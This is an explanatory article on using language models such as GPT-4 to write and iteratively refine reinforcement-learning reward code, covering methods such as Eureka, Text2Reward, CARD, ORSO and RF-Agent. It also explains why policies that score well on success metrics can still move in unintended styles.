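# Writing and Refining Reward Functions from Task Descriptions with Language Models, and Why High Scores Can Miss the Intended Style of Behaviour

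## Reward functions, success metrics and intended behaviour

In reinforcement learning, reward design means writing the reward function. This rule, usually a short piece of code, gives an agent a number for what it does, and training changes the agent to make the total of those numbers as large as possible. Engineers long wrote reward functions by hand, but since about 2023 researchers have passed much of the work to language models. A person types a sentence such as "make the humanoid run as fast as possible", the model writes reward code, an agent trains on that code in a simulator, and the model revises the code based on the results. Rewards made this way often beat hand-written ones on the chosen measure of success. The trained agents may still move in ways nobody wanted, such as crouching when they were expected to stride, or throwing a parcel they should have pushed.

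A large language model (LLM) learns statistical patterns from a vast body of text. It provides background knowledge and can turn an English sentence into working code. A vision-language model (VLM) takes in images or video together with text, and can describe or rate what a trained agent does on screen. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2025) surveys both uses.

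### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. At each step the agent finds itself in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves on to a new state, often with an element of chance. The standard mathematical description, a Markov decision process, consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

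r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. The agent chooses actions according to a policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. Learning is a search for the policy with the highest expected return.

In *EUREKA*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write reward code for 29 tasks, one of which involved a simulated humanoid. The humanoid's policy receives the state as 108 numbers. Twelve describe the torso (its height, speed, rotation and heading), 63 give the angle, speed and force at each of 21 joints, 12 come from force sensors, and the last 21 record the current commands to the joints. The policy's action is a set of 21 new commands, and a physics simulator calculates how the body moves in response. This kind of learning requires more falls than a real robot could go through, so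 simulators run many copies at once. In one set of robot-arm experiments, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for 50 million steps across 2,048 parallel environments.

Ma and colleagues trained their humanoid with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced at OpenAI. PPO alternates between collecting experience with the current policy and updating the policy on that experience. For each action it estimates an advantage A, which is how much better things went after that action than they go on average from the same state. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A large update on a limited batch of experience can ruin the policy, however, so PPO looks at the ratio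 ρ between an action's new and old probability and maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where ε is a small number such as 0.2. Once a good action has become 20 per cent more likely, there is nothing further to gain in that round from making it likelier still. Schulman and colleagues compared variants on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. With no clipping or other penalty on large updates, the average was −0.39, worse than random.

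Nothing in the procedure refers to running. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) points out that the theory and algorithms of reinforcement learning do not depend on where the rewards come from. Apart from the simulator, only the reward function conveys the designer's wishes to the policy.

### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and shaping

The obvious reward is the measure of success itself. Another of the Eureka tasks has a robot arm open a cabinet, and its success measure is 1 if the cabinet has opened past a set point and 0 otherwise. This reward is sparse. An untrained arm moving at random hardly ever opens the cabinet, so nearly every attempt earns zero and the algorithm gets no signal about which attempts were better. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observe that a reward matching the true measure of a task is often unavoidably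 sparse, and that designers replace it with a dense one, which they usually find by trial and error. A dense reward gives graded feedback along the way, such as credit for moving the gripper towards the handle and then for each bit the door opens.

On the 12 tabletop tasks that Lee and colleagues used, policies succeeded 17 per cent of the time when trained on the success signal alone and 74 per cent of the time when trained on the benchmark's hand-written dense rewards.

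Adding intermediate rewards, usually called shaping, can lead an agent to collect those rewards instead of completing the task. One agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal earned a bonus for progress, and ended up riding in a loop to collect the bonus repeatedly. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows when this cannot happen. Its method assigns each state s a potential Φ(s), such as minus the distance to the goal, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over a run of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the discounted additions sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, and the second depends only on the starting state, which the agent does not control, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Without discounting, a full loop on the bicycle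 would earn no net bonus. The paper also proves that any other kind of addition may change which policy is best, unless one assumes more about the environment.

Shaping that meets the theorem's condition speeds up learning without changing the best policy, so it cannot change that policy's style, meaning the manner in which an agent does a task, such as its posture, gait or gentleness. A designer who wants a robot to run upright, even though crouching is faster, therefore needs a term that breaks the condition, such as a bonus at every step for a high torso.

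Terms of this sort can also conflict. Lee and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that has to push a heavy object. It must walk, keep its balance, make contact and push smoothly, and a single number has to represent all of this. Putting too much weight on any one part makes the others worse. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh, Anthropic and its fellows programme, compares reward-writing methods. It describes a trade-off between rewards that are easy to optimise but poorly matched to what the designer wants, and rewards that match well but give the learner too little guidance.

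### The reward design problem

The reward that trains an agent best can differ from the measure of success, so the two need separate names. Singh and colleagues drew this distinction in 2009, in an evolutionary setting. They call the designer's measure fitness, and they define the optimal reward function as the one under which a given learning agent achieves the most fitness.

Their clearest demonstration is a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gains a point of fitness for each step on which it is not hungry. Water brings no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Many of them produced fitter agents than any reward based on hunger alone, and every one that did so penalised thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered, as some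 rewards kept the agent well watered but poorly fed. Sorg, Singh and Lewis make the general point in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that when an agent is limited in its ability to reach its goals, its designer can do better by giving it goals that differ from the designer's own.

Ma and colleagues adapted this for reward code. Their reward design problem has four parts, ⟨M, 𝓡, 𝒜, F⟩. M is a world model, made up of the states, actions and transitions; 𝓡 is the space of possible reward functions; 𝒜 is a training procedure that takes a reward function R and returns a policy; and F is the success metric, which takes a policy and returns a number. The designer can consult F only by running the policy and reading off the score. The aim is to find

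R* ∈ arg max F(𝒜(R)), with R ranging over 𝓡,

that is, the reward whose trained policy scores highest on F. In the language-model version there is one more input, a string l with the task description, and the output is a program. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* writes the target as an average, E[F(𝒜(R))], which allows for the luck involved in any single training run.

The string l goes into the prompt but does not appear in the quantity to be maximised, so F is computed without it. If the sentence were changed to "run as fast as possible with an upright, relaxed stride", the language model might well write different code, but the same F would determine which code was selected.

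This formulation spread widely. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *STRIDE*, took it over for humanoid sprinting, and *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) still states the problem with a fitness function F, which comes either from the user or from an automatic procedure. The version that Lee and colleagues gave in 2026 for their system, Reward Design Agent (RDA), is different. Its score S takes two arguments, a policy and an instruction I, and the aim becomes

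R* ∈ arg max S(L(E, R), I)

where L is the training procedure and E the environment. S rates how well the policy's behaviour matches the instruction.

Once the instruction is fixed, S is mathematically just another function from policies to numbers, so F could have been that function from the start. The older definition also lets F combine several quantities. Wu and colleagues, for example, list stability and energy efficiency alongside sprint speed among the things their fitness score reflects. In practice, though, F has nearly always been whatever the benchmark supplied. Including the instruction in the score accounts for the fact that a policy can reach the goal and still fail the task as stated. A humanoid that throws a package onto the target passes a test of the package's final position, even if the instruction was to maintain contact and push. Lee and colleagues therefore report a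 success rate and an alignment rate separately.

S is harder to compute than a benchmark's F, which is typically a line of code. S has no formula, so a person or a model has to watch the behaviour and judge it. Lee and colleagues use a VLM as the judge, so its mistakes become part of the score. The instruction also only approximates what its author had in mind. If it contains nothing about gait, S gives little reason to prefer one gait to another.

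### Intention, description, reward and metric

Writing a reward with a language model therefore involves four things: what the person intends, the words of the task description, the behaviour that earns reward, and the behaviour that the success metric counts as success. The table shows all four for two tasks. The cube example comes from the glossary of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. The humanoid example comes from the work of Ma and colleagues, and its intention is inferred from the corrections a person gave in one of their experiments.

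| | Cube | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Pick up the cube and hold it at the target height for two seconds | Run upright, on alternating legs, at full speed |
| Task description | Lift the cube and hold it at the green marker | Make the humanoid run as fast as possible |
| Reward function | Separate terms for reaching, lifting and holding | Terms for forward speed and torso height, less a charge for effort |
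| Success metric | Share of attempts that end in a two-second hold | Progress made per step |

Some information is lost from each row to the next. The description of the cube task leaves out the two seconds that the metric depends on. The metric gives 0.8 for eight successful holds out of ten even if the arm jerks throughout, so the glossary has a separate naturalness rating for how closely the behaviour matches the way a viewer expects the task to be done. According to the same paper, task descriptions usually specify what to achieve but leave out much of how to do it. A person who reads "run" fills in the missing details without noticing.

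*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a theoretical paper on what rewards can express, treats the designer who holds the preferences and the agent that maximises reward as separate parties, and allows for a designer who observes more than the agent does. Someone watching a video of the humanoid sees at once that it is hopping. In the 108 numbers, hopping is a pattern spread over many joints and steps, and a reward function responds to it only if its code computes that pattern.

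For the humanoid, the metric F is the current distance covered minus the distance at the previous step, which amounts to forward speed. Two policies that cover the same ground in the same time get the same score, whatever their legs are doing. The reward can be richer than that. One of the rewards that GPT-4 wrote for this task was

exp(v/5) + exp(h/10) − exp(‖a‖/5)

where v is forward speed, h is the height of the torso and ‖a‖ is the overall size of the joint commands. Torso height appears neither in the description nor in the metric. GPT-4 added it to encourage an upright posture, so a little of the intended style did make its way into the code. The weights leave it with very little force. At 5 metres per second with the torso at 1.2 metres, dropping into a crouch 30 centimetres lower would cost about 0.03 in reward, and an extra tenth of a metre per second would bring in about 0.05. Effort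 aside, a policy that could gain that much speed by crouching would earn more by doing so, and Eureka's search, which keeps the reward with the best F, would favour the faster policy as well.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their success metric may not fully match human intent, and they say "running with natural gait" is hard to express in such a metric. In a separate experiment, they replaced the metric with a person's written comments. The person described the first policy's movement as a "forward squat jump".

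## From a task description to reward code

GPT-4 wrote the reward code for the humanoid with the squat jump in one attempt. Researchers tried three ways of turning text into reward in 2023. First, a language model read an account of the agent's behaviour and gave the reward directly. Next, a model filled in a fixed template, and finally models wrote free-form code.

### The language model as judge

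Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, used GPT-3 in place of a reward function. Their prompt joins four pieces of text: a description of the task, the user's objective, a written account of the episode that just ended, and a question asking whether the agent's behaviour met the objective. A small program converts the "yes" or "no" in GPT-3's answer into a reward of 1 or 0 for the agent.

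They tested this on three games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. The agent played the second player and had to learn one user's idea of an unfair offer, such as anything below 30 per cent of the total. The prompt contained either ten splits labelled yes or no, or one split with a short explanation, but never stated the rule. With ten examples, a small neural network trained on the same labels did about as well as GPT-3. With one example, the network's accuracy fell, while GPT-3 remained accurate only when given the explanation. Without it, GPT-3's accuracy dropped by about 32 per cent on average.

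The second set of games consisted of two-player matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player picks one of two actions and the two choices together determine both payoffs. The prompt for these games gave only the name of a well-known concept, such as equality or Pareto-optimality (no player can gain without the other losing), with no examples.

The third game, DealOrNoDeal, is a negotiation of up to 100 steps over books, hats and balls. The objective was a style of bargaining. A "versatile" agent never repeats a proposal, a "stubborn" one keeps repeating the same proposal, a "competitive" one ends up with more points than its partner, and a "push-over" ends up with fewer. For each style, GPT-3 received three sample negotiations, each with a yes-or-no label and a short explanation, but no definition of the style.

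| Game | Rewards correct: baseline | Rewards correct: GPT-3 | Agent correct: baseline | Agent correct: GPT-3 | Agent correct: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 67% | 91% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 19% | 61% | 54% | 88% | 100% |
| DealOrNoDeal | 50% | 90% | 33% | 80% | 84% |

The baseline is the small network, except in the matrix games, where it is GPT-3 without the objective. Agents in the matrix games did better than the rewards they were trained on because an agent needs to find only one acceptable outcome, while GPT-3's answer counted as wrong if it included any unacceptable one.

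These scores depend on formulas that Kwon and colleagues wrote for each style, so "stubborn" means only repeating proposals. A pilot study instead had ten people each pick a style, label three negotiations and later rate the trained agent. Some came up with their own styles, such as polite or ambitious. The agent averaged 3.7 out of 5 for matching the chosen style, against 1.6 for an agent trained on the same labels reversed. An agent trained to do the opposite is easy to beat, but the result suggests that a few labelled examples can convey a style nobody has defined. The wording of the style mattered less than the explanations. Replacing "stubborn" with synonyms, including the rare "froward", lowered GPT-3's accuracy from 97 to 91 per cent, while changing or removing the explanations lowered it to 79.

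In this design, the word describing the style goes directly to the model that assigns the reward. This works because a negotiation is already text. The model gives only one yes or no per episode, so the reward is sparse.

### Filling in a template

Language to Rewards, a 2023 system by Wenhao Yu and colleagues, uses the language model before the agent starts to act. As Ma and colleagues describe it, one model fills in a template describing the desired motion, choosing from listed options and supplying numbers. A second model turns this description into calls to reward functions that engineers wrote in advance, and the reward is the sum of their outputs. The original system used this reward for model predictive control rather than to train a policy. In model predictive control, a controller uses a model of the physics to plan a short way ahead and keeps replanning.

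Ma and colleagues built their own version to compare with Eureka. For the humanoid that was to run as fast as possible, it produced three calls, one asking for a torso height of 1.1, one for a speed of 3.6 and one for a heading angle of 0. Each call charges the agent for the gap between the actual value and the requested one, and all three have equal weight:

−|h − 1.1| − |v − 3.6| − |θ|

Here h is the height of the torso, v its horizontal speed and θ the angle between its heading and the target. The trained policy had a normalised score of 0.0, where 0 is the result of training on the success metric alone and 1 is the result of training on the benchmark's hand-written reward. The three calls therefore gave no improvement over the success metric alone.

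The task is to reach the highest possible speed, but the template allows only a target speed, so an agent running at 5 metres per second would lose 1.4 points for going too fast. The template handles posture better. Below the target speed, a centimetre of torso height counts for about five times as much, relative to speed, as it did in the Eureka reward quoted earlier. But the template has no function for the legs, so a request for alternating strides would have no effect on this reward, however the user phrased it.

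The comparison needs some caution because Ma and colleagues built this baseline while testing a rival system. They helped it by basing its functions on terms from the hand-written rewards, but they acknowledge that the method's performance depends heavily on how much engineering goes into the template, which makes a fair comparison difficult. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) made a separate adaptation and could apply it effectively to only two tasks in ManiSkill2, a set of simulated robot-arm problems. Their adaptation represents an object as a single point, which doesn't work for pushing an office chair.

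In a cleaner test, Xie and colleagues removed every if-else statement from the experts' own reward functions, which left a template-like sum of terms. The stripped rewards did about as well as code that GPT-4 wrote without examples on three short tasks (lifting a cube, moving a cube and turning a tap), but they failed on three harder ones. They still had the experts' variables and knowledge, so the failures came from their form. A plain sum cannot make the reward for one stage depend on finishing the stage before.

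### Writing free-form code

Text2Reward and Eureka both have GPT-4 write the whole function. They differ mainly in what they put in the prompt about the environment. Xie and colleagues use a summary in the form of Python classes, which an expert on the environment prepares. For a robot arm at a table, the prompt contains, in order:

1. The robot and its actions, here a Franka Panda arm controlled by seven numbers between −1 and 1.
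2. The usual parts of such a reward: the distance from gripper to object, the difference between the object's state and its goal, a charge for large actions, and optional constraints on the object or the robot.
3. The classes, which list what the code may use. A cube has a position, a velocity and a function that reports whether it is still. The robot has joint angles, a measure of how far the gripper is open, and a function that checks for a grasp.
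4. Hints, including one that a staged reward with nested if-else statements can make training more stable.
5. The instruction, such as "Pick up cube A and lift it up by 0.2 meters", with a request to explain the task first and then write a function that returns one number.

In the few-shot version, the prompt also includes a worked example. A program searches a library for the stored instruction most similar to the new one, then adds that instruction and its reward code to the prompt. It leaves out any expert solution to the current task.

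A Python interpreter then runs the code. If the code crashes, GPT-4 gets the error message and tries again until the code runs. Xie and colleagues checked 200 functions that GPT-4 had written without this feedback. They found errors in 13 of the 100 written without an example and in 10 of the 100 written with one. More than half of these errors involved attributes that GPT-4 had used wrongly or made up. With the feedback, the error rate fell close to zero.

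Eureka, by Ma and colleagues, does not use the expert's summary. Its prompt contains the task sentence, some general advice, and the part of the simulator's source code that computes the agent's observations, which a script extracts. GPT-4 must return the total reward and each component separately, and may use only variables that the environment defines. Eureka draws 16 independent samples instead of repairing faulty code, and in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.

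*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* starts from a prose description of the system, because source code is not always available, for instance when the environment is a physical machine. One model call extracts the names of the states and actions and matches them to positions in the data, another writes the reward, and simple tests check that the code runs and returns output of the right type and shape. Over ten complete runs on each of five tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1 nano, both this system and Eureka did worse on average than the simulator's default reward on every task, although the best of the ten runs often beat the default. The result from a single hand-picked function is therefore weak evidence of what a typical attempt would produce.

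Xie and colleagues tested Text2Reward on 17 manipulation tasks, seven from ManiSkill2 and ten from MetaWorld. On 13 of them, policies trained on GPT-4's reward code matched or beat those trained on the experts' rewards, in both final success rate and speed of learning. This is a fairly strong result because the training settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards. Policies for picking up and stacking cubes also worked on a real robot arm.

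Six further tasks had no expert reward, so Xie and colleagues watched 100 recordings of each and agreed on which had succeeded. A one-legged hopper succeeded in 100 per cent of recordings for moving forward, 99 per cent for front flips and 100 per cent for back flips. A four-legged robot, the Ant, succeeded in 94 per cent for moving forward, 98 per cent for lying down and 95 per cent for waving a leg. Human viewers can notice odd movement that a formula would miss, but these viewers were judging their own system and recorded only a pass or a fail.

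### Cost, readability and expressiveness

A judge like GPT-3 has to answer a question about every episode throughout training. Kwon and colleagues had limited resources for querying GPT-3, so in the two simpler games they collected its answers in batches and reused them. Reward code needs only a few queries before training starts and then takes almost no compute to run. Testing it takes much longer, because finding out whether a reward works requires training a policy on it. Xie and colleagues report half an hour to ten hours per policy, and testing Eureka's first 16 samples takes up to 16 training runs.

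Template calls are the easiest to check, since three lines with three numbers are unlikely to do anything unexpected. Free-form code takes longer to read, but a programmer can trace each term and change it. A judge gives only a series of answers, so there is no rule to inspect.

The order is almost reversed for how much each can express. A judge can work directly with words like "polite" or "stubborn". Code can reward anything a programmer could calculate from the available variables, including stages and conditions, but someone has to turn the style into a calculation first. A template can express only what its engineers planned for.

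### What the code adds to the sentence

The model has to supply whatever the instruction leaves out. The Ant's leg-waving reward is short enough to go through in full. The instruction was "Control the Ant to stay in place while waving its right front leg." GPT-4 wrote the following, shown here in words:

| Line of the reward | Effect | Source in the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 0.1 × the torso's speed along each horizontal axis | Discourages drifting | "stay in place" |
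| Subtract 1.0 × the gap between torso height and 0.75 | Keeps the body at one height | None |
| Subtract 0.1 × the torso's rotation speed about each axis | Discourages turning and rocking | "stay in place", read broadly |
| Add 0.2 × the speed of the right front leg joint, and the same for its ankle | Pays for movement of that leg | "waving its right front leg" |
| Subtract 0.1 × the speed of each joint in the other three legs | Keeps the other legs still | Implied at most |

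The code treats "waving" as joint speed in either direction. Swinging the leg half a radian each way once a second earns the same reward as trembling a twentieth of a radian each way ten times a second, because the average joint speed is the same. Nothing in the code rewards the Ant for lifting its foot off the ground. The weights also let the agent move other legs a little and still gain reward overall. If moving the right front leg shakes one joint of another leg at the same speed, the agent gains 0.2 and loses 0.1.

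The first reward for the squat-jumping humanoid had similar gaps. GPT-4 rewarded forward speed and penalized effort and joints at their limits. It also set a fixed penalty for falling, which the code defined as the torso tilting more than about 41 degrees from vertical. The reward had no term for torso height or the order in which the legs moved, so a squat jump with a reasonably upright back lost no reward for its style.

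Weights can matter as much as the choice of terms. In one of Eureka's two-handed tasks, pouring from a kettle into a bucket, the hand-written reward led to success in 11 per cent of attempts. GPT-4's revision kept the same inputs and the same three components but changed the scales and weights, and Ma and colleagues report a success rate of 91 per cent.

GPT-4 probably copied its weights for success and grasping from the worked example in each prompt. The expert's reward for moving a cube gives 5 for success and 1 for a grasp, and the expert's reward for lifting one gives 2.25 and 0.25. GPT-4's few-shot versions swap the pairs, giving 2.25 and 0.25 for moving and 5 and 1 for lifting. Xie and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's reward for moving a cube had the same structure as the expert's but different weights. They took this as a sign that language models can tune these values, but copying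 is a simpler explanation for the printed code.

Running the code does not reveal bad choices that cause no error. Given no examples, GPT-4 wrote a reward for opening a cabinet door that adds a full point at every step when the handle is still, whether the door is open or shut. The robot therefore loses that point while it is moving the door. Other choices become apparent only when someone watches the resulting behaviour. When the Ant was told to lie down, for example, a user had to specify which way up.

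### Which variables the code can use

A reward function can use only the quantities that the environment makes available. The class summary names each quantity, and if GPT-4 invents a name, the code crashes and GPT-4 has to fix it. Raw observation data is riskier because code that reads the wrong position can still run. In Eureka's humanoid experiment with human comments, GPT-4 added a penalty for having both feet off the ground, which a code comment described as a penalty for jumping. It calculated the penalty from positions 54 and 55 of the 108 observations, counting from zero. According to the order in the observation code, those positions hold the forces at two joints, and the force sensor readings start at position 75. The code ran, but it didn't measure whether the feet were off the ground.

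Even when the data is labelled correctly, a model has to choose which parts of it to use. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (Heng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats this choice as a separate search problem. Its "reward observation space" consists of the variables that a reward function uses and the operations it performs on them. GPT-4 alternates between looking for different variables and writing new formulas for the ones it has. If the best reward function falls short of a set success rate, GPT-4 goes back to choosing variables.

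To guide the choice, the system keeps a table showing how many earlier rewards used each variable in the environment and how much credit the variable has for their success. The system divides each reward's success score equally among its variables, so a reward with four variables and a score of 0.8 adds 0.2 to each. Rewards that failed to run do not count. The prompt encourages GPT-4 to favour variables with high credit and little use. Eureka, by contrast, keeps only the latest best reward and its results in the prompt when it revises, so it has no record of what earlier attempts used.

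On 20 tasks with two robot hands, Heng and colleagues' method did better than Eureka on nine, equally well on five and slightly worse on six. They attribute the six worse results to success thresholds that were too high, which kept GPT-4 switching variables when it should have been improving formulas. With a fixed threshold of 0.1, the method slightly outperformed Eureka on two of the six, at 0.54 against 0.50 and 1.00 against 0.96. In a separate comparison on one of the door-closing tasks, adding the table raised the success rate from 0.37 to 0.59.

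Dividing credit equally is crude, because a variable that contributed nothing gets the same share as a decisive one. The table also records only success, so for the running humanoid, torso height would gain credit only by appearing in rewards that produced fast policies.

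## Revising the reward from training statistics

GPT-4's first attempt at a reward may work well or hardly at all. Eureka therefore has GPT-4 write many rewards at once, trains a policy on each, and has GPT-4 revise the most successful one using the statistics from its training run. Later systems mostly keep this loop but change how they allocate training runs or how much of the history from earlier rounds they use.

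### Eureka's search loop

One search goes as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently, all from the same prompt.
2. PPO trains one policy on each function that runs, and the success metric F gives each policy a score.
3. Eureka picks the function whose policy scored highest and turns its training record into text, called the reward reflection.
4. GPT-4 receives the original instructions, the chosen code and the reflection, and writes 16 revisions.
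5. After five rounds, the search returns the highest-scoring function from any round.

Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times from scratch for each task, because a single search can end with a mediocre reward. This required up to 400 training runs per task, and each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. They then trained five new policies on the final reward and averaged the results.

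During the search, each candidate reward gets only one training run, so a reward can win a round by luck. Each round also builds on the previous round's winner, even if an earlier round produced a better reward. The search keeps the best reward so far for the final output, but GPT-4 may revise a worse one in later rounds.

Revising rewards helps more than making extra first attempts. Ma and colleagues also used the budget of two rounds for 32 first attempts, and the best of these did worse on both of their benchmarks than the best reward after two normal rounds.

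### Reading the reflection

F can show that a reward worked badly, but not which component was at fault. GPT-4 has to write reward code that returns each component separately, so Eureka can record the average value of each one at regular points in training. The reflection lists these values along with F and the average episode length.

The standard advice is for GPT-4 to rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero. If a component hardly changes, the advice is that training cannot improve it as written, and GPT-4 should consider rescaling, rewriting or dropping it. GPT-4 should also rescale any component that is much larger than the others.

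One of the published examples is ShadowHand, a simulated five-fingered hand that turns an object to a target orientation. Each success brings a new target, and F counts consecutive successes. GPT-4's reward had a single component, exp(−20d), where d measures the gap between the object's orientation and the target. Part of the training record looked like this:

| Statistic | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Maximum |
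|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation reward | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Consecutive successes (F) | 0.00 | 0.83 | 8.83 | 9.29 |
| Episode length | 7 | 384 | 434 | 482 |

The jump in episode length suggests that the hand soon stopped dropping the object. After that, the rotation reward stayed flat while the number of successes grew tenfold. The reward probably stayed flat because each success brings a new and distant target, which keeps the average gap much the same however quickly the hand works. Under a literal reading of the standard advice, though, this component would count as a failure.

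GPT-4 described the component as "mostly adequate". It noted that episode lengths varied and added a penalty for large angular velocities to make the spinning more stable. The next score was 10.43, up from 9.29.

The new code doesn't match GPT-4's description of it. When the object's rotation speed ω is above 5, the penalty is exp(−10(ω − 5)), and otherwise it is zero. The penalty is close to 1 just above the threshold, but falls to 0.007 at 5.5 and almost to zero at 6, so the hand can avoid it by spinning the object faster. A low average penalty in the next reflection could mean that the hand had learned either to turn the object gently or to spin it fast. The higher score is also weak evidence that the change helped, because it came from one training run and was the best of a new batch of 16.

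The same process produced the humanoid reward exp(v/5) + exp(h/10) − exp(‖a‖/5), which has terms for speed, torso height and effort. The previous version was exp(v) + exp(h). In training, its speed component rose from about 1 to 204, while its height component stayed between 3.25 and 3.31. GPT-4 concluded that height had little effect on learning, scaled down both terms and added the penalty for effort. The score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

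This revision happened to favour posture. For a humanoid running at 5 metres per second, height counts about nine times as much relative to speed as before. But the reasoning behind the revision was weak. The height component's values, between 3.25 and 3.31, correspond to a torso height of about 1.18 to 1.20 metres, which the humanoid maintained from the first checkpoint to the last. A component that successfully holds an agent in a posture should have nearly constant values, yet the standard advice lists dropping such a component as an option.

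### The 2023 results and the human normalised score

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on nine tasks from Isaac Gym, a physics simulator, and on 20 tasks with two robot hands. They report that it outperformed expert rewards on 83 per cent of the 29 tasks. They also report that it matched or beat the expert rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the other 20. Those 24 tasks are 83 per cent of the total, so the 83 per cent they report appears to include ties.

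F has different units in different tasks, such as speed for the humanoid and time for a balancing pole. To average across them, Ma and colleagues use the human normalised score:

(F_method − F_sparse) / |F_human − F_sparse|

F_sparse is the result of training on the success metric, and F_human is the result of training on the expert's reward. A score of 2 therefore means twice the expert's gain over F_sparse.

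The normalised score becomes very large when the expert's reward barely improves on the raw metric. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports humanoid scores of 3.01 with the raw metric, 5.89 with the expert's reward and 5.44 with Eureka's, which gives Eureka a normalised score of 0.84. On the cabinet-opening task the three figures were 0.04, 0.11 and 0.52, which gives about 6.9. One of Ma and colleagues' cabinet rewards reached 11.98. To keep such cases from dominating the average, they first limited each task's score to between 0 and 3. The average improvement over the experts was then 52 per cent.

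To test how much reflection helps, they also ran a version in which GPT-4 received only the values of F. The average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6 per cent, and the drop was larger on tasks with many state variables. This comparison averages over restarts, while the main results use the best restart, so it shows how a typical search performs.

Eureka's rewards often differed from the experts' in substance as well as in wording. Ma and colleagues calculated both rewards at every step of training and found that the two were less correlated on harder tasks. The correlation was −0.30 for the cabinet reward that reached 11.98, so one reward tended to rise when the other fell. Ma and colleagues see such cases as new principles of reward design.

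### Spending fewer training runs

Eureka uses most of its compute to train policies on rewards that turn out to be poor. CARD, which Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) present in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, screens out some of these rewards before training. It trains a policy on the first reward and keeps recordings of successful and failed attempts. When GPT-4 revises the reward, CARD applies the new code to the old recordings and checks whether the successes receive more reward than the failures. It compares average reward per step, because successful attempts usually end early and would otherwise score lower than long failures.

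Strictly, a reward is "order-preserving" if every success scores higher than every failure. In practice, Sun and colleagues set a threshold of 80 per cent for the accuracy of the ordering. If a reward falls short, they send it back to GPT-4 with the result of the check, without training on it.

CARD's rewards were as good as or better than the experts' on 10 of 12 robot-arm tasks, and clearly better on three. CARD used about 14,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per task, compared with about 663,000 for Eureka. A third round of revision lowered performance considerably on two of the easier tasks.

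The check rules out some bad rewards, but a reward that passes can still be bad. A reward that gives a signal only at the moment of success passes perfectly, yet such sparse rewards are often very hard to learn from. The check also does not compare successes with each other. If one recording shows a smooth movement and another a violent one, and both movements reach the goal, a reward can rank either recording higher and still pass.

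*ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reduces wasted training. Eureka trains every candidate reward for the full period, even if it is plainly failing. ORSO keeps one partly trained policy for each reward and repeatedly decides which to train further. Always choosing the current leader is risky, because some rewards produce quick early progress and then stall. ORSO's preferred rule tracks the total amount by which each candidate has fallen short of the best and divides training to keep these totals balanced. Within a fixed training budget, it found rewards that performed 56 per cent better on average than those from methods like Eureka, and it used up to eight times less computing.

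The decisions depend on the task's own metric. For the humanoid, that metric is speed alone, so a reward that produced an upright but slower run would lose its share of training early.

### Using more of the search history

Other systems keep the training runs and try to learn more from them. RF-Agent organises its rewards with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Each node of the tree holds a design idea, the reward code, its score and its training statistics. To choose which node to revise, the search moves down the tree, at each step taking the branch with the highest value of

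(Q − Q_min)/(Q_max − Q_min) + λ(√(2 log(N_parent + 1)/N) + v)

Q reflects the best scores found in that branch, and N counts how often the search has visited it, so the square-root term favours branches visited less often. The term v comes from the language model's estimate of whether the reward could produce an expert-level policy. The weight λ shrinks over time, which shifts the search from exploring towards improving the rewards it has already found. The model then revises the chosen reward in one of five ways. It can change the structure, adjust the weights, borrow components from high-scoring rewards, reason about the sequence of revisions that led to it, or write a new reward unlike the rest of the tree.

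Gao and colleagues compared RF-Agent with Eureka on seven Isaac Gym tasks, with 80 rewards and the same number of training runs for each method. Using GPT-4o, RF-Agent had an average normalised score of 2.68 and Eureka 2.00. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, the averages were 1.70 and 0.63.

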